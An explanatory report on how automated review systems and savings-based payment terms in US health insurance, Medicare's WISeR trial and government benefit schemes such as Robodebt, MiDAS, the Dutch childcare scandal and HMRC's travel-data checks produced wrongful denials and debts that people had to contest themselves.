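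CVS also planned to predict how many appeals its denials would cause, which an internal presentation in March 2020 listed as a "top priority." CVS had collected the data and expected a first version of the model within a month, but told the subcommittee that it never put the model into use. A forecast of total appeals might have helped CVS decide how many staff to hire, but it would not necessarily have identified which patients were likely to appeal.

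### How a savings model could learn the same pattern

Even without building a model to predict appeals, an insurer could end up targeting people who rarely appeal. Suppose it calculates the net savings from each past denial as the price of the care minus anything it later paid because of an appeal. It then trains a model to predict net savings based on the patient's file, and asks its reviewers to focus on the requests with the highest predicted savings.

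Two patients might have the same injury and equally valid requests for $10,000 of nursing care. The first patient's hospital appeals 40 percent of its denials, and the second's appeals 2 percent. Nine in ten appeals succeed at both. Ignoring the cost of handling appeals, past denials saved the insurer an average of $6,400 at the first hospital and $9,820 at the second. The model therefore ranks the second patient's request higher, and reviewers spend more time looking for reasons to refuse it. This can happen even if a doctor signs every denial and nobody designed the model to look for people who don't appeal.

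Removing the hospital's name might not help, because a patient's address, language or type of plan could carry some of the same information. The underlying problem is that the training data count savings as success, so a wrongful denial that nobody appeals looks the same as a correct one. Both save the full $10,000. A wrongful denial saves nothing if it is overturned, so the model learns to avoid only the errors that people contest.

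The published descriptions of the UnitedHealthcare and CVS models don't list appeals among their inputs, so there is no direct evidence that either model worked this way. Like the example, though, CVS's calculation counted the cost of mistaken approvals but not of wrongful denials. An investigator with access to a model could test it by entering pairs of files with identical medical facts but different hospitals or addresses. Mello and colleagues describe a related risk with tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. If such a tool learns from the past behavior of an insurer that has always rejected a certain kind of appeal, it will predict that the insurer can safely keep denying those requests.

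### What the insurers say about human review

UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS told the Senate subcommittee that their software could approve requests but that only people could make final denials on medical grounds. UnitedHealth also maintains that nH Predict does not decide coverage. The subcommittee found no document showing that software at any of the three companies had issued a final medical denial by itself.

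It is still unclear how much the software influences the person who signs. CVS said its reviewers could see the software's recommendations, although it did not direct them to read the recommendations or base decisions on them. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI-written summary may give a reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. The software's influence is clearest with PxDx, where a Cigna doctor signed each denial but, according to former employees, added no medical judgment.

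Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led the 2024 investigation, has kept pressing UnitedHealthcare on this point. An October 2025 letter from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) asked whether the company still barred AI from making final denials, and what it had done to keep predictions from unduly influencing its staff. The July 2026 letter, which Senator Josh Hawley also signed, repeated both questions and asked for records of complaints about algorithms.

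The 2026 letter argues that the disproportionate effect of prior authorization on post-acute care has, "if anything, intensified" since the first investigation. UnitedHealthcare's figures are more mixed. Its denial rate for nursing facilities barely changed, from 12.6 percent in 2022 to 12.9 percent in June 2024. Its rate for inpatient rehabilitation fell from 71.4 percent to 66 percent, though smaller insurers averaged 41 percent. The letter's figures for people who already lived in nursing homes are more troubling. NaviHealth denied them skilled nursing care more than three times as often as it denied other members, and nearly 50 percent more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers did.

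### The lawsuits

Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, but none of the three cases has produced a final ruling on whether the companies' software wrongly denied care. The UnitedHealth case, which the Lokken and Tetzloff estates filed in Minnesota in November 2023, has shown the most about how courts may treat such claims. In February 2025, the judge let the claims for breach of contract and good faith proceed, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's five-level appeals process because the delay could cause irreparable harm.

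Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the contract claim rests on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win by proving that UnitedHealth let an algorithm make those decisions in place of clinicians, without proving how many denials were wrong.

The case may still produce better evidence of whether anyone tuned the system to end coverage too early. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360 reported that they include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment.

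The case has moved slowly. To sue on behalf of all affected members, the plaintiffs need the court to certify them as a class. In May, the court moved the deadline for their expert evidence on certification to September 14. UnitedHealth then asked to add a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that challenge rates filed with a regulator. In August, the plaintiffs objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026).

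The Humana case in Kentucky also concerns nH Predict. In August 2025, a judge let part of it proceed because the claims were largely about whether the insurance contract permitted AI in claims review, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2025). The plaintiffs had until June 25, 2026, to request class certification but told the court in May that they needed more time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026).

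The Cigna case, filed in California in 2023, rests on a state rule requiring insurers to investigate claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way, The Hospitalist reported. The plaintiffs argue that spending 1.2 seconds per claim cannot meet that standard. Cigna was still fighting the case in late September 2026, according to Potter.

Courts have acted faster against governments than against private companies. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare*, reviewed 31 US lawsuits and reported harms involving medical AI. Judges often ordered states to stop using algorithms that cut people's benefits, while private companies' systems stayed in use longer.

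## Contractors paid from the spending they prevent

Insurers and governments often hire other companies to review requests for care. If the contract pays the reviewer a share of the spending it prevents, the reviewer earns money from a wrongful denial that no patient or doctor contests. It would earn nothing extra from that denial if it were paid the same fee for every decision, even with the same software and staff.

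### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorization. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, introduced it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run through 2031. It covers steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery, some knee surgery for arthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. A different technology company reviews the requests in each state.

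CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets a doctor ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every denial. The doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.

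A formal appeal is much harder. Before anyone can appeal, the doctor must warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay, provide the treatment, bill for it and wait for Medicare to deny the claim. If the doctor or patient won't risk having to cover the cost, they can only resubmit the request or give up.

The company earns a fee for each denial that stands and nothing for an approval. To set the fee for a request made in advance, CMS starts with the average Medicare payment for that service in the region. It subtracts a percentage for claims that Medicare's regular contractors would have denied anyway, then applies a payment rate and a quality adjustment. Courthouse News reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial, puts the payment rate at up to 20 percent. For a $1,000 procedure, subtracting 3 percent and applying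 a 20 percent rate would give a fee of $194 before the quality adjustment.

The company loses the fee if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. It also pays for every review but can earn only one fee per patient for a given service. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this encourages accurate first decisions. That is true when doctors keep resubmitting, but if a doctor drops the request, the company keeps the fee and pays for no more reviews.

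The quality adjustment reflects how accurate and timely the company's decisions are, and CMS audits help determine the score. But according to records EFF obtained, a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 percent. Suppose a company issues 10,000 correct denials, and adding wrongful ones would trigger the full 10 percent cut. Adding 1,000 wrongful denials that nobody contests would lose it money, but 1,200 would raise its income slightly, before review costs. Beyond that point, the score no longer discourages further errors, although CMS can also withhold payments or remove the company from the trial.

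### The agency's case

CMS has good reasons to look for waste. It cites estimates that waste accounts for about a quarter of US health spending and that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Doctors in traditional Medicare have a financial interest too, because they generally earn more when they provide more services. Unnecessary surgery can also injure patients.

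Results from earlier Medicare programs also support prior authorization. Prior authorization contributed to a fall in Medicare spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. When Medicare required authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no resulting increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths.

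But Medicare's regular contractors handle authorization in those programs. CMS bases their pay for reviewing claims on what the reviews cost, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The programs are therefore evidence that prior authorization can save money, but they provide little evidence about reviewers who keep part of the savings. Paying a company from savings does have advantages for the government. The government owes little if the company finds little waste, and the company has a reason to look harder than a reviewer with a guaranteed income might.

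### What happened in 2026

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in rural Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for an injection to treat his back pain. On a trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval and had to return about a month later. His clinic then asked him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt. By June, he had not gone. A patient who drops out at this stage may never receive a denial to contest.

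In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, staff reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. In early February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes these problems and letters in which CMS warned four of the six companies. The companies whose replies CMS released mostly blamed the rushed start.

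That explanation is plausible for the delays, because a company earns its fee by denying a request, not by leaving it unanswered. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which would have earned it no fees on those requests.

CMS status reports obtained by EFF show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the program's first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more requests than it approved. In March, CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". A doctor who receives a blank letter can't tell what to correct before resubmitting. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its review deadlines, according to Healthcare Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial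 WISeR Program*.

In Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. More than half the requests that failed at first were therefore approved after review, which suggests that human review helps, but also that the first screening stopped many valid requests.

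These figures don't show how many final denials were wrong. CMS chose the services because it suspected overuse, so a high denial rate could be justified. In June, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) wrote to CMS asking for each state's approval, dismissal and appeal rates. Those rates would help, but checking a random sample of denials would be more informative.

CMS has also begun exempting doctors whose requests the companies usually approve. The National Law Review gives the threshold as 90 percent, while Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) gives it as 80 percent. Because the company's own decisions determine who qualifies, a company that denies more requests also keeps more doctors under review.

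The trial may not last until 2031. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but Hanson notes that lawmakers could use the next spending bill to stop the trial. The temporary law that funds the government expires on December 11. If the trial continues, it may expand to cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, which a 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists as possible additions. Patients would have much more to lose from a delay in those services than in most of the current ones.

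### EviCore's "dial"

EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary, reviews requests for more than 100 insurers. Its software scores each request on how likely it is to be approved, automatically approves those above a cutoff, and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. Only a doctor can issue a final denial. But five former employees told ProPublica that EviCore could change the cutoff, which some insiders called "the dial," to send more requests to review. For example, a request that scores 80 percent would be approved automatically if the cutoff were 75 percent, but a person would review it if the cutoff were 95 percent.

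Suppose 300 of every 1,000 requests score between 75 and 95. With a cutoff of 75, the software approves all 300. Raising the cutoff to 95 sends them to reviewers instead. If reviewers deny 15 percent, that produces 45 more denials, although neither the scores nor the medical guidelines have changed. The extra reviews can only add denials, though some of these may be right, since people can notice problems the software missed.

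EviCore's incentive to raise the cutoff depends partly on its contract. Some insurers pay it a flat rate for reviews. Others use risk contracts, in which EviCore takes responsibility for paying a category of claims. In ProPublica's example, an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans. If EviCore holds spending below that amount, it keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. Under a contract that lets EviCore keep all the savings, wrongly denying a $1,000 scan could earn it $1,000 if nobody contests the denial, about five times the fee in the WISeR example.

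Even a flat rate doesn't remove the pressure to deny, because EviCore must persuade insurers to renew their contracts. It tells them that every $1 they spend on its services will save them $3 on medical care and other costs. Former employees said that when savings looked too small to impress clients, the company adjusted the algorithm, sometimes without the clients' knowledge. Insurers could also ask EviCore to adjust it to approve more requests when doctors or employers complained about too many denials.

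Cigna says that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. Both statements could be true even if changing the cutoff increases denials, because reviewers can apply the same guidelines to more cases. They may also have little time for each case. A doctor who joined EviCore in 2018 said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour.

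EviCore fully or partly denied almost 20 percent of requests in Arkansas, while Medicare Advantage plans denied about 7 percent in 2022. This comparison is weak evidence of excessive denials, because EviCore specializes in expensive procedures that may need closer scrutiny.

EviCore can also save money without denying anything. In a 2019 presentation to Vermont's Medicaid program, it reported that requests for radiology scans had fallen by 16 percent and those for cardiology scans by 38 percent in little more than a year. The company calls this the "sentinel effect" and attributes it to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate procedures. Doctors say the difficulty of fighting the reviewer also deters legitimate requests. Under a risk contract, EviCore profits from the drop in both kinds of request. A WISeR company earns its fees only on denials, so it doesn't profit when a doctor decides not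 to order a procedure.

### Recovery auditors and the returned fee

Medicare's recovery auditors check paid claims and recover improper payments from hospitals, doctors and suppliers. Medicare had traditionally paid contractors a fixed annual budget, but Congress required it to pay recovery auditors a share of what they collected. Critics objected that this encouraged aggressive denials, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Base fees were 9 to 12.5 percent for most claims and 14 to 17.5 percent for medical equipment, according to ICD10monitor's *General Question for the Week of January 16, 2017* (2017).

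Under a 2005 contract with CMS, an auditor had to return its fee if the hospital or doctor won at the first level of appeal, but could keep it if they won only at a higher level. CMS later required auditors to return the fee if they lost at any level, according to AAPC's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says*.

CMS then tried to delay auditors' fees. Auditors could normally collect a fee about six weeks after CMS demanded repayment from a hospital. Under the new terms, they would have waited until the second level of appeal, which meant 120 to 420 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Appeals court invalidates CMS contract with RACs*. One auditor, CGI Federal, sued. A federal appeals court ruled that the plan violated contracting rules because it departed from customary commercial practice, according to the American Hospital Association's *RAC contract provision would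 violate federal law, appeals court rules* (2015).

Returning the fee helps only when someone contests the decision. In the earlier gain formula, replace the value of the claim with the contractor's fee, f. If the contractor must return the fee after a reversal but pays no further penalty, its average gain from a wrongful denial is

f(1 − aw) − ac − d

As before, a is the contest rate, w is the success rate, c is the cost of handling a contest, and d is the cost of issuing a denial. Having to return the fee costs the contractor faw on average. If nobody contests a denial, a is zero and the rule makes no difference.

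Suppose the fee is $200, the contractor must return it when a contest succeeds, and nine in ten contests succeed. If people contest 10 percent of wrongful denials, returning the fee costs the contractor an average of $18 per wrongful denial. If they contest 60 percent, it costs $108. The rule should therefore work better against recovery auditors, who often face hospitals with billing departments, than against reviewers whose denials mostly affect patients and small clinics.

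The rule is also weak when people do contest. A contractor risks little by denying a claim, because if it loses its fee, it has earned the same amount as if it had approved the claim, apart from the cost of the review and the contest.

### Payment terms that change the incentive

The table compares five kinds of contract, using the same $200 fee, 10 percent contest rate and 90 percent success rate. It shows how much more a contractor earns from a wrongful denial than from an approval, before the contractor's costs. The penalty and the deduction are invented.

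| Payment terms | If the denial stands | If someone gets it reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of savings, kept after a reversal | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Share of savings, returned after a reversal | $200 | $0 | $182 |
| Returned share plus a $1,000 penalty per reversal | $200 | −$1,000 | $92 |
| Flat fee per review | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Flat fee, minus $2,000 for each error found in a random 5 percent sample | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |

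At this contest rate, the penalty would have to exceed about $2,000 to remove the average gain. Even then, a contractor that could predict who would give up might profit by denying only those people's claims. Regulators can also impose penalties, but these may be small. Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000 for more than 77 violations, or roughly $200 each.

A flat fee removes the contractor's direct gain from denials, but also its direct reward for finding waste. A contractor paid this way may spend the least by letting software approve everything. A client that wants savings will then look for another contractor, so in practice a flat fee may come with the same pressure that former EviCore employees described.

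Random checks find wrongful denials whether or not anyone contests them, so the contractor gains nothing by making its denials harder to contest. The checks must also cover approvals, with similar deductions for mistakes, or the contractor could avoid deductions by approving everything. Someone independent of both the contractor and the payer's budget office should judge the sample, since the payer also saves money when a wrongful denial stands.

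CMS already audits WISeR companies' decisions, but the results can change their pay by only a small percentage, and most of it depends on the number of denials. Without asking any company to change its software, CMS could instead pay a fixed amount per review and make a large part of that payment depend on audited accuracy.

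## Benefits systems that make people prove the computer wrong

A government agency that reviews benefit payments with its own staff rather than a contractor often has a savings target. An uncontested false debt counts toward that target just as a real one does.

The burden of proof decides who loses when evidence is missing. False debts become much more likely when the agency shifts that burden to the people it says were overpaid. Suppose a computer flags 1,000 people as overpaid, and 600 of them owe nothing. If the agency must prove each debt, it will find no good evidence against most of the 600. If each person must disprove the debt and only 40 percent reply, 360 people end up with debts they don't owe, even if every honest reply succeeds. The number of false debts then depends on who replies as well as on how good the data are.

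### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, which Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that people on benefits reported every fortnight with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. Employers often reported a single figure for the year. When the records didn't match, DHS asked the person to explain. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights and inferred that anyone whose average exceeded their reported income had under-reported.

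Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. She owes nothing, because Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight.

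DHS had compared these records for years, but only to decide which files to investigate. Staff picked about 20,000 a year, contacted each person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide pay details. Under Robodebt, DHS planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, most with no DHS employee involved. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, examined the scheme in 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), DHS deliberately left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters to make people respond online.

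To disprove a debt, people needed payslips up to five years old, although the DHS website had advised keeping them for six months and some employers had closed. Some letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact. Some people replied and correctly confirmed their annual total, but the system then averaged it and raised a debt. It could add a 10 percent penalty, and DHS could take the money from current benefits or tax refunds.

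People who objected could ask for a reassessment, then a formal review, and then go to a tribunal. But many didn't know they could ask for a reassessment, according to *Challenging debts*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report. A legal service persuaded DHS to halve one South Australian woman's debt of about A$14,000. She paid the rest, although she didn't believe she owed it, because she was "so exhausted by the process." Some tribunal members refused to accept averaging as proof, but legal centres said that DHS usually settled for a smaller debt before the hearing, which helped the individuals but left the method untested.

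A senior official told the senators that the burden of proof had not changed, because DHS had always asked people for evidence of their income. That is partly true, but staff used to contact the employer when a person couldn't explain the mismatch.

The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. It also presented the package as a defense against fraud, and Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat." The royal commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule.

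Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging. After public criticism grew in late 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful.

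In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. It referred neither official to prosecutors, because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial. An outside review is evidently a weak safeguard if the agency can choose what the reviewer sees.

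In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. A second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on June 23, 2026, adds A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), which averages A$3,800 each before any adjustments. Payments should start before the end of 2026. But according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people had to register by March 6, 2026 to receive anything. Robodebt wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, so attrition may have kept some valid claims out of the compensation scheme as well.

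### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in 2013, went further than Robodebt by inferring fraud from a mismatch, not just a debt. A mismatch can suggest that someone was overpaid, but it can't show that the person lied.

MiDAS looked for conflicting information on a person's claim. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) describes a questionnaire meant to resolve such conflicts and establish whether the claimant had intentionally misrepresented anything. But because of a data-import fault, the system often accused people on incomplete information, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*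 (2016) reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. State auditors found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. In 2014, its notices were so inadequate that people could not appeal in time.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), only 8 percent of the findings that people appealed were upheld. The article calls this a 92 percent error rate, though strictly it is an overturn rate, like the 90 percent alleged against UnitedHealth. The two rates may have been close here, because Michigan re-examined some of the cases and found that the system had been wrong 93 percent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

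The Associated Press (2017) noted that the 93 percent applies to findings the computer made. The agency later began reviewing about 28,000 cases from the same period and reversed 47.5 percent of the accusations it had reviewed by May 2017. Employees may have played a larger part in these cases, which would explain the lower rate.

The state had reason to worry about overpayments. A 2011 audit had criticized the agency for missing them during the recession and put the cost of mistakes and fraud at $260 million. Improper payments during the pandemic were far larger, at least $3.9 billion according to Bridge Michigan. MiDAS had accused thousands of honest people of fraud, but it could not penalize some people who committed fraud on pandemic claims because nobody had programmed it to handle certain kinds, such as false documents.

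Local reporters, state auditors and a member of Congress pressed the agency to re-examine its findings. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action by people it had falsely accused. It also chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance. The main account of what went wrong is *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the House of Representatives. From 2013, the administration checked more applications before paying. A model trained on correct and incorrect past applications flagged suspicious new ones using several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff then checked the flagged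 applications by hand and could demand more documents. The country's data protection authority later found the use of the citizenship indicator discriminatory.

Other parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. In April 2014, the administration decided to stop the allowance of about 302 parents who used one childminding agency, more than a month before inspectors visited the agency's office. After the visit, officials concluded there was no evidence of fraud there. Senior officials assumed that about 80 percent of parents in such groups were at fault and 20 percent were innocent, but they had no data to support this.

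The administration gave parents little or no explanation. To restore the allowance, they had to produce many documents, and a missing signature or a partly unpaid contribution could cost them the whole year's allowance. If a family received €10,000 and owed the childminder €1,000 of its own money but paid only €800, the administration could demand all €10,000 back, although the family had already spent it on childcare. The poorest parents received the largest allowances, so they also faced the largest debts.

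The law didn't clearly require the administration to cancel the allowance. In 2009, the government's lawyer advised that the administration could reduce it instead and called the stricter reading only "arguable", but the administration chose that reading anyway.

It also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent between 2012 and 2019. They had to repay the full debt in 24 equal monthly installments, and those who couldn't might lose their car or home. In a random check, 94 percent of these labels were unjustified by 2020 standards. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record or explain their reasons, so it doesn't show that 94 percent of the people were honest.

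Many Dutch parents contested the decisions and lost. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report* (2024), a second parliamentary inquiry found that the court had known of the "disastrous consequences" for years. Low success rates on appeal can therefore be as misleading as low appeal rates. The administration treated its victories in court as proof that it was applying the law correctly.

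The administration itself took far too long to handle objections, partly because of how it was funded. It received €25 million a year for extra checks on condition that it recouped the money by reducing incorrect benefit payments. In December 2018, a new director had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them had spent the previous months on checks to meet this target. This is unusually direct evidence that a savings target made decisions harder to contest.

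The pressure had grown in 2013, after news that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. The fraud did not involve childcare benefits, but ministers demanded a harder line on all benefits.

The National Ombudsman exposed the childminding agency case in 2017. Officials treated it as an isolated mistake until 2019, when journalists and members of parliament forced them to look further. Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021) reported that about 10,000 families had wrongly faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned that Friday.

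Compensation has been slow and possibly too generous. In 2024, many victims were still waiting for effective help, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The government first expected several thousand victims but has compensated 44,000 people. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) relayed a newspaper's report that at least 20,000 of them were not victims and that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings about this. Each received at least €30,000, so if the newspaper's sources are right, the mistake cost at least €600 million.

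### British child benefit and travel records

Once HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, starts paying Child Benefit to a family, it may not hear from them again until the child turns 16, so it often doesn't learn that a family has moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how HMRC tried to find these families. The Home Office checked claimants against airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have left the country for 12 weeks or more.

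Airlines send this data before departure, so it includes people who never board. One mother appeared to have taken a flight when she was in the hospital with sepsis, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry*. Other parents had flown out and come home by ferry or train, or had landed in Dublin and driven back to Northern Ireland. HMRC knew the data had gaps. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped anyone who was still working in Britain.

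When the full program began in August 2025, those staff weren't available. HMRC used temporary workers instead, decided that the payroll check was too hard for them, and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC stopped each family's payments when it sent the first letter. Parents had a month to send evidence such as return tickets, bank statements, and letters from a school and a doctor. Those who had traveled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions.

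| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches HMRC investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Dropped after a payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Found eligible after an inquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Found ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Still open | 0% | 3% |

In the pilot, HMRC checked payroll records before stopping any payments, but in the rollout it checked them only afterward, so 5,327 families lost their payments although HMRC's own records could have cleared them. HMRC maintains that these decisions were not automated, since an employee approved each suspension, but without the payroll check this approval evidently gave families little protection.

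The share of people found ineligible is also hard to interpret, because HMRC ended payments to anyone who didn't reply. Many of them had probably moved abroad, but others may have missed the letter or given up. The published outcomes don't separate the two groups. Yet HMRC treated the high share in the pilot as support for stopping payments immediately.

During the rollout, HMRC began letting parents confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents, and it attributes the lower share of ineligible claims partly to this change. Some parents who had left the country may have kept the benefit by lying on the phone. The earlier demand for documents may also have cut off parents who were entitled to it. To find out, HMRC would need to investigate a random sample of people from both groups, including those who never replied.

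HMRC estimated that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 percent of spending. It had originally put the annual loss from people leaving the country at only £10 million to £30 million. It expected the travel data to save £366 million over five years, but the first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of what HMRC had assumed for the first year.

The errors came to light within weeks. HMRC handled 132 calls about the program in one week in mid-September and 3,205 in the last week of October, while reporters and members of Parliament raised individual cases. HMRC then restored the payroll check, apologized and stopped opening new cases. By the end of December, it had finished 93 percent of the inquiries into eligible families, leaving roughly 1,000 still waiting. When it restarted the program in March 2026, it checked payroll records first, gave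 parents at least a month to reply before stopping payments, and opened only 50 cases a week.

### Simple rules, mixed motives and silence

Little of this required advanced technology. Robodebt's central step was division, and the British program compared travel dates. The Dutch administration did use a learning model, but the all-or-nothing rule turned small errors into ruinous debts, and officials stopped payments to whole groups without needing a score for each parent. Better predictions would not have corrected either practice.

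The officials' motives also varied. Australian ministers wanted savings, and at least two officials deceived others about the scheme. Dutch politicians were reacting to a fraud scandal, and the tax administration had money to recoup. In Britain, a staff shortage led to the most damaging change. Michigan's agency had faced criticism for missing overpayments. These governments could make false accusations without intending to, because in each case the accused person had to correct the error and the agency could act before any independent hearing.

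In Australia and Britain, officials also cited the small number of formal challenges in their defense. When Australian tribunal cases about benefit debts rose from 3,387 to 4,354 in a year, DHS said Robodebt was not to blame, because only 0.1 percent of its cases reached the tribunal, compared with 0.7 percent under the manual system. But a lower rate can still produce more cases if the number of reviews grows. For example, 0.7 percent of 20,000 reviews a year is 140 cases, while 0.1 percent of 200,000 is 200. The rate also leaves out everyone who paid or gave up before reaching the tribunal.

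HMRC pointed to the low number of complaints it had received and to the £3,200 in compensation it had paid to 51 people by April 2026. It had temporarily stopped payments to more than 14,000 families whom it later cleared, and they and others had made over 22,500 calls. HMRC compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress, and it told the National Audit Office that payments mostly followed complaints. A parent who had just spent weeks proving that she lived in Britain would usually have had to start a second dispute to be compensated.

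## Customer-service agents and automated charges

Companies can also charge a customer first and leave the customer to prove the charge wrong. Since the fall of 2024, the car rental company Hertz has used automated scanners from the company UVeye to look for damage at some US airports. The scanners take thousands of photographs as a car leaves and returns, and software compares the two sets. According to The Star's *AI is making sure you pay for that ding* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, the system automatically sends the renter a damage report. A Hertz employee reviews the report only if the renter objects after getting the bill.

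### Damage bills from a scanner

The table shows what three renters said Hertz charged them in 2025. Kelly Rogers's bill comes from the same article, Patrick's from Ismail's *This Is What Happens When Hertz’s AI Scanner Finds Damage* (2025), and Adam Foley's from CBS News' *Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages*. A dash means there is no published figure.

| Renter | Damage reported | Repair | Fees | Total | Discount for quick payment |
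|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Rogers | Dent in a door | $80 | $115 | $195 | $65 within a day |
| Patrick | One-inch scuff on a wheel | $250 | $190 | $440 | $52 within two days, $32.50 within a week |
| Adam Foley | Two small dents | $160 | $190 | $350 | – |

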